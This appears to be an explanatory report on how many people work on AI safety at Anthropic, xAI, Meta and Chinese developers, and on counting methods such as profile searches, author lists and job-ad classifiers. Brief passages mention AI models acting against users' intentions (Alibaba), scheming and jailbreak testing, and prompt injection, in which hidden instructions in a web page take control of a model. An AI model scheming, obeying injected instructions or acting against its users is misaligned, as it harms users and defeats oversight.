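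The next people to remove from the list are outside collaborators, such as Greenblatt. LLMpeople files him under Anthropic, although his entry there describes him as chief scientist at Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organisation. Anyone who copied the directory's total would count him as Anthropic staff. An outsider should also remove fellows, who work with Anthropic's researchers for a limited period without joining the permanent staff. Fellows are harder to identify because a paper may give Anthropic as their affiliation.

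The list must also exclude people who have left the company and employees who mainly work on something else. A list drawn from 2025 papers would still include Sharma, who left in February 2026. An engineer on the training team may be listed as an author after spending two weeks helping with one experiment. The primary-team rule would count that engineer under training, but a reader usually can't tell from the paper which team the engineer is on.

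Here is how the deductions might work, with 134 as the starting point and invented numbers for the rest:

| Step | People removed | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on the list | – | 134 |
| Outside collaborators and fellows | 25 | 109 |
| People who have left Anthropic | 15 | 94 |
| Employees who mainly do other work | 30 | 64 |

The final 64 would be 1.3% of 5,000 employees. Other plausible deductions could easily give 40 or 100. The directory also covers Anthropic's researchers generally and reports from more than one year, so a count of safety authors from a single year would start from a different number.

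Anthropic has not given the sizes of the teams, so the result can only be compared with the circulating percentages. All 134 people in the directory make up 2.7% of current staff. If the wiki's lower figure of 15% is right today, more than 600 safety staff must be missing from the directory.

A gap this large is possible because many safety jobs rarely lead to papers. Safeguards engineers maintain classifiers, investigators look into misuse, and security staff have good reasons not to describe their work in public. A new alignment researcher may also take a year to publish anything. But most of the missing 600 would have to be in the jobs that rarely lead to papers, since alignment and interpretability researchers publish often enough that an outside list should include a large share of them. The paper check therefore can't refute the wiki's percentages, but it suggests they can be right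 only if "safety" includes at least product safety.

Comparing the number of safety authors with the number of all Anthropic authors would make the problem of missing staff worse. The company generally keeps its capabilities research private, so the people who do that research are less likely to appear as authors. If 100 of 134 published researchers worked on safety, the ratio would be about 75%, even if another 1,000 researchers were training models and publishing nothing.

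### Departures that change the count

Resignations from Anthropic were widely reported in 2026 but barely affected any of these figures. Sharma's departure in February reduced the number of safety staff by one. Dylan Scandinaro's move to OpenAI that month to run its Preparedness team probably reduced it by one more, depending on what he did at Anthropic.

The best-known departure, Jacob Coxon's, would reduce Anthropic's safety headcount only if the count included people who build the models. Coxon, who resigned in September over the danger of AI that improves itself, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Millions of people saw his posts on X.

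## How many people work on safety at Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers?

xAI had two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025, and by mid-February 2026 it may not have had a dedicated team at all. The evidence for a very small team comes from former employees and from the company's own survey answer. For Meta and most Chinese developers there is little evidence of any kind about size. Meta names its safety teams without giving their headcounts, and among the Chinese developers only Z.ai has given the Future of Life Institute a number.

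### Where xAI's "two or three people" comes from

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article, that xAI's AI safety team "consisted of just two or three people for most of 2025". They appear to have been the first to publish this figure, which came from two of their sources. They had interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X, among others. Neither xAI nor Musk responded to their request for comment. The article must date from the first days of February 2026, because it refers to events in January as "last month" and Orain (2026), a Basque news site, repeated the figure on 3 February.

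The journalists described the team's job as preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with xAI's chatbot, Grok. This work is closest to the frontier safety boundary. Product safety and model behaviour had their own senior leaders, so the two or three people probably did not include everyone working in those areas.

The figure also leaves out the safety teams at X, which merged with xAI in March 2025. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, those teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, but struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. A product safety count for the merged company would have to include them and could be much higher than three.

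xAI's survey answer of June 2025, three FTEs and one more in product safety, fits the former employees' number well. The company had little reason to make its team look smaller than it was, and the former employees had little reason to make it look larger. They could have read the survey answer, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, but people who worked at the company would hardly need it to count three colleagues.

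Others described the number less accurately when they repeated it. Orain called the group a "security team", probably because Spanish and Basque use one word for both safety and security, but an English reader would take that to mean people who protect computers from intruders. Mentat compared the two or three people at xAI with roughly 200 at OpenAI, which makes OpenAI's team 67 to 100 times as large. But the OpenAI figure probably includes people who build guardrails and write rules for the models. Siddiqui and colleagues more fairly compared xAI's team with the "dozens" of people on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. If "dozens" means 30 to 60, those teams were 10 to 30 times as large as xAI's.

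Mentat also used the figure in a summary of staffing in March 2026, although the Post's sources were describing 2025. Most of the people they counted had probably left by March.

### Devin Kim's account of the team

The most detailed description of xAI's safety team comes from a lawsuit. Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in California on 9 June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. *Complaint, Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, contains only his side's allegations, and he is seeking damages.

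Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He alleges that in December he complained to managers about how few people and resources the company devoted to safety. That month, xAI told the Future of Life Institute for its index that it had no safety team yet, so this part of his account is easy to believe.

In June 2025, while still in charge of research tools, Kim began working with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, to study political and racial bias in Grok. He moved to the AI safety team full time in July, after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. There he also helped collect data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Under the primary-team rule, Kim counts toward the safety headcount only from July, though he began safety work in June. If the team had two members before he joined, his transfer would have increased its headcount by 50% without xAI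 hiring anyone.

Kim does not give the team's size, but he names Alex Pan as a member and mentions presenting his findings to "other members" in or after August. Counting Kim, the team had at least three people, or four if Hendrycks was a member and not just an adviser. This matches both the upper end of the Post's range and xAI's answer to the survey.

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, fired him on 15 September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety work to the company's leaders. Kim alleges that Ba told colleagues "AI safety is useless" and said on another occasion that AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit two days after Kim filed it.

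Kim alleges, in a single sentence near the end of his account, that most of the safety team left xAI after his dismissal. This is his most important allegation for the headcount. In a team of three, "most" could mean two people. Kim does not say when they left, whether they resigned or whether xAI replaced them.

*xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim repeated his main claims at a New York City Council hearing in October. When asked about his dismissal, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a SpaceX government relations manager, said she did not know about it. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Neither of them said anything that helps establish how many people were on the team. Kang also reports that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, so he has a professional interest in the subject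 as well as a financial interest in the case.

### Who was left after the departures?

Siddiqui and colleagues report further departures in early December 2025, when three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. Not all three would have belonged to the team of two or three, so subtracting them from its headcount would be a mistake.

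Later that month, Grok began producing sexualised images of real people on a large scale. After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more people to its AI safety team and advertised new safety jobs. One was for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and violations of child safety rules. Filling this product safety post would increase a broad safety headcount, but it would not replace someone who had studied cyberweapons or biological risk.

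SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and more people left within days. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks. One of the co-founders was Ba, whom Nolan describes as the leader of xAI's research and safety efforts. If Kim is right about Ba, the person in the company's most senior safety position thought safety work was useless. A careful count of safety researchers probably would not have included him, so his departure may not change the total.

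Two former employees told The Verge that xAI had practically stopped doing safety work (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). The first, who had left earlier that year, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI," and that the company had let its safety team go. He said the models went through little or no safety review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. The second said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That can't be literally true if the first was right about the filters, since somebody had to maintain them.

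Both sources were anonymous and had left xAI, the second before the reorganisation, so they may not have known about people the company was hiring that month. The first source's phrase suggests that xAI dismissed its safety staff, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues reported that senior people had announced their own departures. This disagreement affects how to judge xAI's intentions, but not the headcount.

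Field adds that the new organisation chart, which Musk shared on X, did not mention a safety team. This is weak evidence by itself, because three safety researchers could have worked in any of the four areas Musk divided the company into without appearing on the chart. Those areas were the main Grok model and voice, coding, images and video, and Macrohard, a project to simulate entire companies in software. Together with the accounts of Kim and the two former employees, though, the chart makes it fairly likely that xAI no longer had a dedicated AI safety team by mid-February.

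Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok have left since SpaceX bought the company, some because xAI laid them off or fired them. All the co-founders except Musk have also left. The figure of 50 covers Grok staff in general. Even if it included everyone on the 2025 AI safety team, they would have made up at most 6% of the departures, and some of them had almost certainly left before the sale.

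### Musk's reply and the July 2026 finding

Musk responded to the criticism by arguing that xAI did not need a safety team. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, he thinks safety teams are powerless and exist only to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". Since he was defending the lack of a team, his reply gives no reason to doubt that the team had gone.

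His argument has some merit. A small safety team can't do much if managers ignore it, which is what Kim alleges about Ba. Engineers who test their own work thoroughly might prevent more harm than three specialists whose advice nobody takes. But the engineers need time to test, and somebody has to check that they do it. Field's second source said engineers at xAI pushed changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no person reviewed them. The LessWrong commentary notes that Musk did not address this claim.

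His reply can't be turned into a headcount. Taken literally, it would mean that every employee works on safety, much like Anthropic's statement that safe systems are a "collective responsibility". Under the primary-team rule, the count would be zero.

In July 2026, with no survey answer from xAI to go on, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there or of any continuing engagement with existential safety. Its reviewers also had several criticisms of xAI's work:

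- xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could do AI research.
- No procedure connected a breach of one of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.
- Its safety framework did not establish who had the authority to make such decisions, or any body to advise on them or audit them.

The framework dated from 20 August 2025, when Kim was still at the company, and nobody had updated it for nine months. That would be expected if most of the people responsible for it had left. But a team with too little time or influence could leave the same gaps, and the word "meaningful" allows for a few people, if the reviewers considered that number too small to matter.

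The reviewers' finding is also not a separate count of staff. The institute relies partly on investigative journalism, so the articles in the Post and The Verge may have influenced its reviewers. The reviewers can't have used Kim's complaint, because he filed it six days after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

There is therefore good evidence that xAI's AI safety team was tiny in 2025, and fairly good evidence that it no longer existed by February 2026. The number of people xAI has hired for safety work since then is unknown.

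### Meta's two named teams

Meta's safety staff are part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division the company formed after paying $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. According to Fortune (2026), Scale's Alexandr Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, completely rebuilt Meta's AI organisation. In March 2026 Zuckerberg created an Applied AI unit, which took in engineers and developers to help collect data. Any safety engineer who moved to that unit would no longer be counted as safety staff, despite still working at Meta.

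Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026), which covers the division's first large language model, lists two groups as its authors, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team". The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) list the same two groups. All three reports use the singular "Team" for the first group, which suggests that Meta's similar survey answer also referred to one team, not three.

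If Meta published the size of that team, the number would probably combine alignment research with frontier safety, and outsiders could not separate the two. The AI Security Team is even harder to classify. The April report covers protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, which belongs under security. It also covers prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of a model. Defending against that is arguably product safety.

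Meta credits teams instead of individuals, so an outsider can't count the authors. The only names on the front pages are the contacts for readers: Summer Yue in April, Yue and Nathaniel Li in June, and Li alone in July. This gives a minimum of two people over that period. The July change doesn't show that Yue had left, since a team can choose a different contact for each report.

The amount of work in the reports suggests a team much larger than two. The April report is more than 150 pages long and covers topics including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, jailbreaks, flattery and scheming. Meta released the other two reports within eleven weeks. Before it added safeguards, Meta judged that Muse Spark probably reached its "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. People therefore also had to train the model to refuse dangerous requests and build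 systems to detect persistent misuse.

But not all of this work requires staff on the two teams. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Muse Spark, and external red-teamers looked for jailbreaks. Meta used public tests as well as its own and automated many of the attacks. For the June model, it reused the safeguards it had built for Muse Spark. Other engineers at Meta may have done much of the training and monitoring. Either 20 people with good tools and outside help or a less efficient group of 80 could perhaps produce these reports.

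The index grades can't be used to estimate headcount either. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with more internal and external testing and a more detailed safety framework. A company can make these improvements without hiring anyone, by publishing more of what its staff already do.

Under a broader definition of safety work, Meta might have more safety staff than any other developer, because it also has to moderate Facebook and Instagram. Most of those moderators presumably don't work on Muse Spark, so a headcount that included them would largely measure the size of Meta's social networks.

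### DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers

Alibaba Cloud has at least two groups that work on safety. The Future of Life Institute describes a "two-layered" arrangement, with one team that works on the Qwen models and a security team for Alibaba. Its reviewers slightly raised Alibaba Cloud's and Z.ai's grades for safety frameworks because both had dedicated safety teams. Alibaba has never returned the survey, so the reviewers must have learned about its teams from other material.

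They also found Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against users' intentions. Somebody at the company must therefore test for this tendency, and that work is closer to alignment than to censorship or network security. It could involve three people or fifty. The size of Alibaba's security team would be a poor proxy for its safety headcount, because the team may spend most of its time protecting the group's other businesses.

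DeepSeek did not receive the same credit. The institute lists no safety framework of the company's own, only a commitment framework that the three Chinese developers in the index have signed, and reviewers found little to evaluate in DeepSeek's governance. This is much weaker evidence than exists for xAI, whose former employees described a tiny team and named or mentioned people who had left it. The reviewers mainly lacked documents on DeepSeek, so the company could have no safety researchers or a team that does not publish under its own name.

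The institute tries to reduce this problem by explaining Chinese regulation to its reviewers, one of whom, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. It still can't assess staff whom a company doesn't mention publicly. Its index also leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, so it provides no evidence about safety staffing at these three companies.

Chinese and American developers would be hard to compare even with full headcounts. China's rules make a company responsible for what its public chatbot writes, including on politically sensitive subjects, so it needs people to filter and check the answers. These employees can make up most of a safety headcount. Zhipu's figure of 50 in 2024 included 48 people in content security.

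Chinese rules create much less demand for alignment researchers. In its summary of Chinese regulation on existential safety, the Future of Life Institute found no applicable binding law or technical standard, only speeches and policy guidance. One guidance document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, calls on developers to "strictly prevent" a loss of control that could threaten human survival. The guidance gives companies a reason to work on the problem but does not require them to employ anyone for it.

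Suppose a Chinese developer has 60 people in content compliance and 5 in AGI safety, while an American one has 30 people in product safety and 30 in AGI safety. The Chinese company has more safety staff if all of these people are counted (65 against 60), but only one-sixth as many if the count is limited to AGI safety. A newspaper could use these figures to argue that either company takes safety more seriously.

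Leaving out all compliance staff would undercount safety work, because some of what they do is the same as product safety elsewhere. Engineers in Beijing and San Francisco do the same job when they stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, but the engineer in Beijing may also use the same classifier to block criticism of the government.

A headcount would be most useful if it were broken down into content compliance, other product safety and alignment research. Z.ai's latest answer, "10+" people on one team, covers only product safety.

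### The best figure for each company

"Unknown" in the table means that none of the company documents, survey answers and press reports discussed above gives a number, not that the number is zero. Chinese-language company pages or the author lists of technical papers could provide better figures for the companies in the last three rows.

| Company | Best figure | Date | Boundary | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
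| xAI, 2025 | 2–3 people | Most of 2025 | AI safety team; roughly frontier safety | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| xAI, 2026 | Unknown; probably no dedicated team in mid-February | February 2026 | AI safety team; roughly frontier safety | Field |
| Meta | Unknown; two teams named | July 2026 | Alignment, frontier safety and AI security | Meta |
| Z.ai | "10+" people | July 2026 | One product safety team | Future of Life Institute |
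| Alibaba | Unknown; two groups described | July 2026 | Model safety and company security | Future of Life Institute |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | July 2026 | None stated | Future of Life Institute |
| Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent | Unknown | – | – | None; outside the index |

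## How are safety researchers counted from profiles, author lists and job postings?

Outsiders can estimate a developer's safety headcount without the company's help by using LinkedIn profiles, the author lists of research papers, and job postings. Profiles and author lists provide names to count. Job postings show only whom the company hopes to hire, so turning them into a headcount requires a large and doubtful assumption.

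People who count safety staff often mix these methods with guesswork. Stephen McAleese did so in 2022 and again in September 2025, when he estimated the size of the whole AI safety field. He listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked on safety, and added up the results in full-time equivalents.

### McAleese's company figures

In 2022 McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable:

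1. web pages that list all the researchers at an organisation
2. people who work there, whom he asked
3. publications and forum posts, from which he counted distinct authors
4. LinkedIn's figures for the number of employees

A full list of safety staff is the best source, but it is the hardest to find for a frontier developer. A nonprofit with ten researchers can put them all on one web page, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish a full list. For these two companies, McAleese used publications instead. He collected the papers that DeepMind had tagged as safety research and counted their authors. For OpenAI, he sorted the papers by hand before counting authors.

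The table shows his figures for technical staff. The ranges are his own 95% intervals, which he gave only in 2022.

| Company | 2022 | Range in 2022 | His confidence in 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low | 40 |
| Meta | Not listed | – | – | 5 |

His 2022 count covered work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which is close to AGI safety. The 2025 count also covered evaluations, jailbreaks and AI security, so it extended to frontier safety and some product safety. He listed non-technical staff separately, with 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in both years.

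McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The four companies in the table account for 90 of the 600, or 15%. If his estimate is right, most technical safety researchers worked outside the companies that build the most capable models.

The fall from 20 to 15 at OpenAI is weak evidence of a real decline, since the 2022 figure could have been anything from 5 to 50. Rohin Shah's growth rates provide a rough check on McAleese's estimate of 20 for Google DeepMind. They imply that the company had 16 to 26 people working on AGI alignment and frontier safety at the end of 2022.

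### Are his company figures too low?

One reader was surprised by how few people McAleese had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 and asked what his criteria were. He replied that he had looked at the companies' research agendas and output and included teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. As far as he knew, each company had a few such teams. He accepted that his counts might be too low because both companies had grown so quickly. He also said his approach could miss employees who sometimes work on safety, who might together add a lot of labour if a company had many of them.

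When asked how he reached his figures in general, he said he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess". A reader therefore can't trace his figure of 15 for OpenAI to a list of names.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that McAleese was really counting people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. McAleese agreed, and said his count would leave out, for example, someone who divides their time between ordinary model benchmarks and new alignment methods. The same researcher estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had entered 10. If he could miss nearly half the staff at a center with a public staff page, he could easily have missed as large a share at a company without one.

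Another reader pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between his two counts. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. The reader suspected that he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that his current total should therefore be 50–100% higher. Raising each company's count by that much would give 45–60 people at Google DeepMind, 23–30 at OpenAI and 60–80 at Anthropic.

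A change in how McAleese estimated past headcounts weakens this argument. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding to its current size, but in 2025 he used its current size for every year since its founding. His 2025 graph therefore includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, six years before the company had an AGI safety team. That change alone would raise the historical figures, even if the 2022 count had missed no one. However, McAleese also said he had added more organisations, which fits the reader's theory.

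Some of McAleese's errors made his total too high. He entered Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. In 2022 he at first counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, as independent. A reader noticed that about half of the most prominent ones already worked at organisations on his list, including DeepMind. McAleese then looked up every author from the previous six months and kept about 80 who belonged nowhere else.

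Mistakes like these affect the total for the field much more than the count for a single developer. His company figures are probably too low, since he based them on teams whose work he could see.

### Searching professional profiles

A profile search at a single company usually has four steps:

1. Select everyone on LinkedIn who gives the company as their current employer.
2. Keep profiles with words such as "alignment", "interpretability" or "red team", and drop those with words that suggest another job, such as "sales".
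3. Read what is left, or have a language model read it, and decide who does safety work.
4. Remove duplicates and people who have left without updating their profile.

The keyword search misses people whose profiles are vague. Many researchers and engineers at AI companies have the title "member of technical staff", and the search won't find those who add no detail about their work. LinkedIn members report their own skills, as the OECD's *LinkedIn data* notes, so modest or secretive employees are harder to find. The search also picks up the wrong people, such as a marketing manager who writes about "stakeholder alignment".

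LinkedIn's list of a company's employees is unreliable. In August 2025 it showed 6,500 people at OpenAI, which had about 1,700 employees in autumn 2024. OpenAI may have hired very fast, but contractors and people with no real connection to the company probably make up part of the difference.

The 6,500 comes from *How much technical talent is there?* by Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026). They ran a large-scale search of profiles to find out whether IT consultancies employed people who could be hired for AI safety projects, and used the same method on well-known AI companies as a check. They counted machine-learning research talent, meaning people who can build and train a model from scratch, and did not count safety staff separately. But anyone counting safety researchers would face the same difficulties.

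To test their method, the researchers collected 585 profiles and had two people judge each one by hand. Of these, 153 met the definition and 432 did not. One keyword filter found 46 of the 153 experts (30%) and wrongly accepted 8 of the 432 others. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model given the full profiles, found 90 experts (59%) and wrongly accepted 11 others.

The filter missed so many researchers partly because it rejected any profile containing words that were more common among people who weren't researchers, such as "leader", "management", "customer" and even "today". A similar filter for safety staff would probably exclude the head of the safety team.

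Schons and colleagues got their best results by combining three keyword filters with three language models. The combination found 79% of the experts and wrongly accepted 7.4% of everyone else.

### Why half the names can be wrong

An error rate of a few per cent can ruin a count when most employees don't work on safety. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff, 200 do safety work. A keyword search correctly finds 160 of them (80%) but also wrongly tags 144 of the other 4,800 staff (3%). Of the 304 names it returns, 47% are wrong.

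With the combined error rates Schons and colleagues measured, the result would be worse. The search would find 158 of the 200 safety staff and wrongly tag 355 other people, so 69% of the 513 people tagged would not be safety staff.

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the total. The tagged share of the company has two parts, the safety staff whom the search finds and the other employees whom it tags by mistake:

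tagged share = 0.80 × true share + 0.03 × (1 − true share)

In the first example the tagged share is 304 ÷ 5,000, or 0.0608. Solving for the true share gives:

(0.0608 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.04

Four per cent of 5,000 is 200, so the correction gives the right total, but it doesn't identify which 144 of the names are wrong.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate, the share of other staff whom the search tags by mistake. With an assumed rate of 2% instead of 3%, the same 304 names would give an estimate of 262 safety staff, and with 4% they would give 137. At 3%, a company of the same size with only 125 tagged names would have an estimate of about minus 32, which would mean that the assumed rate was too high for that company.

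An analyst can estimate the error rates of a keyword search by testing it on people whose jobs are already known. But rates measured at one employer may not apply at another. For example, hardly anyone outside AI research at a consultancy would mention "evals" in a profile, but engineers on many OpenAI teams might, so searching for that word would tag many more people at OpenAI who don't work on safety.

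Schons and colleagues had a related problem with their own results. The table shows their estimates for five AI companies in August 2025, with 80% intervals.

| Company | People on LinkedIn | Machine-learning research staff | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 237 | 166–414 |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 96 | 61–173 |
| xAI | 3,000 | 31 | 17–59 |
| Meta | 70,000 | 27 | 3–105 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 9 | 1–26 |

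Schons and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had nine researchers, which they acknowledge is implausibly low. Their keyword filters picked out between 76 and 276 people there. They had no language-model readings of Anthropic's profiles, so the estimate depended on keywords and on a starting assumption about the share of staff who are researchers. They assumed about 1% for an organisation with 1,000 to 10,000 staff, which is reasonable for a consultancy but far too low for a company whose main business is building AI models.

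The estimate for OpenAI is probably much too low as well, although it did use language models. The three models accepted between 397 and 845 of the company's profiles, and the combined method reduced the number to 96.

To count a developer's safety staff, an analyst would need either a starting assumption about how many people there work on safety or reliable error rates for that company. An analyst who assumes the number is small will tend to produce a low count.

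### Collecting the authors of safety papers

Papers are better evidence of what a person works on than job titles. The analyst gathers a company's publications from a given period, decides which are about safety, merges the author lists and works out where each author works. Decisions made during this process can change the result a great deal, as two surveys of company research show. Both surveys counted papers rather than people, but counting authors starts the same way.

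For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They checked the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv, a preprint server, for titles containing safety terms. They kept a paper if a company had published it on its own site or if the first author gave the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. An earlier version of the study missed some relevant papers because of a mistake in the code.

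The first-author rule is simple, but it can miss staff. Suppose a paper's first author is a doctoral student at a university and the other four are Google DeepMind researchers. Unless the paper is on DeepMind's website, the count leaves out all four. Including every paper with any company author would capture them, but it would also add many more outsiders to remove.

The count depends at least as much on what qualifies as safety research. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback in training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. An analyst who considers this product development would exclude 39% of the papers before counting any names.

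Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted a wider range of papers, including those on the safety and reliability of products already in use. They had a language model classify papers by title and abstract, and found 383 from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The longer period and the two extra companies, Meta and Microsoft, partly explain why this count is higher than Delaney and colleagues' 80.

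Strauss and colleagues mainly used OpenAlex, a public database of research, which contained no papers from Anthropic. Anyone counting from OpenAlex alone would find no safety researchers at Anthropic, so the team also collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They did not do the same for Meta, so they probably undercounted its work.

The study gave each author a single affiliation, even those with two employers, with preference for the 11 companies and universities it covered. A visiting researcher who listed both Anthropic and a small nonprofit would therefore be counted under Anthropic. The rule is less helpful for someone like Anca Dragan, who divided her time between Google DeepMind and Berkeley, because the study covered both.

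Fractional authorship divides the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper. This is a sensible way to compare research output, but a headcount should include both people, so an analyst has to count the individual names.

Author lists miss everyone whose work stays unpublished. Delaney and colleagues say a company might keep safety research private because publishing it could help attackers get round a safeguard, or help competitors if the research also makes models more capable. Sometimes nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper. They found no papers on AI control, so any list based on their collection would have missed a researcher at one of the three companies who worked only on control. Author lists also include outside collaborators, fellows and people who have since left, as the attempt to check the claims about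 Anthropic's staff showed.

Some analysts count publications instead of people, which gives the share of a company's publications that is about safety but not a headcount. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He found a clear downward trend in Anthropic's safety share. One reader pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and others that the companies publish little of the research that makes their models more capable. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share even if nobody leaves the safety team. Finke himself said the biggest fault was that he treated every publication as equal, so a blog post by one person counts as much as a year's work by 20.

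### Estimating the people on neither list

An analyst with both a profile list and an author list can use their overlap to estimate how many people are missing from both. Biologists count animals in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a profile search finds 120 safety researchers at a company and the author lists give 90, with 60 names on both. Together the lists contain 150 different people (120 + 90 − 60). Of the 90 authors, the profile search found 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of the safety staff as a whole, then 120 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is:

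120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The estimate is that 30 people appear on neither list.

The calculation assumes that authors are no easier to find on LinkedIn than their colleagues, but they probably are. Someone who publishes has a reason to keep a detailed profile and use words like "interpretability" in it, while an engineer who maintains classifiers may do neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and because the analyst divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

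The same lists could come from a team of 240, made up of 90 authors and 150 others with sparser profiles. If the search finds 60 of the authors and only 40% of the others, also 60 people, the analyst again sees 120 profiles and 90 authors, with 60 names in common, and again estimates 180. He has missed 60 people and cannot tell from the two lists.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 20 of the 120 profiles belong to people who don't work on safety and never publish, the correct estimate is 100 × 90 / 60 = 150, not 180. If 15 of the 90 authors have left the company and don't appear among the profiles, removing them also gives 150. Failing to match names also raises the estimate, as when someone publishes as "J. Smith" but uses "Jenny" on LinkedIn. Ten such failures would reduce the overlap from 60 to 50 and raise the estimate from 180 to 216.

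Analysts therefore have to remove false positives before combining the lists. An analyst who puts the raw 304 names from the earlier example into this formula will greatly overestimate the size of the safety team.

### Classifying job advertisements

Job advertisements describe duties in much more detail than most profiles, and companies publish them voluntarily. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, show how to sort these advertisements on a large scale in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*. They were looking for people who build AI systems of any kind, but the same steps would work for safety.

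Researchers had experts label 1,023 American job advertisements by hand, based on the duties described and not just the job title. They wrote more than 60 rough rules from these labelled advertisements. One rule accepted any advertisement with the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", and another rejected any with "attorney" in the title. The researchers used the rules to label 50,000 more advertisements and trained a classifier on the results. They then tested the classifier on 108 advertisements they had labelled by hand. It found 43 of the 45 relevant ones and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63.

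That is a good result on a test set in which nearly half the advertisements were relevant. Only about 0.3% were relevant in the full data, which covers 484.6 million advertisements since 2010. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in a thousand irrelevant advertisements, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million it found would be errors. Safety jobs are rarer still, so a classifier for them would have to be even more accurate.

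Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated the number of AI developers from job advertisements by assuming that, within each occupation, the share of workers who develop AI matches the share of advertisements that involve developing it. For example, 52% of advertisements for data scientists involved developing AI, so they counted 52% of working data scientists. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs. They estimated that the United States had 519,000 AI developers in March 2026. Their centre's older and broader definition would have given nearly 28 million.

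Estimating safety headcount from job postings assumes that safety's share of the postings matches its share of staff. This assumption is much riskier for a single company that is growing fast. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, including 100 who work on safety, and advertises 200 jobs, including six in safety. Safety makes up 3% of the postings, so the method gives 30 safety staff, less than a third of the true number. For a company that has just decided to start a safety team, the estimate would be too high.

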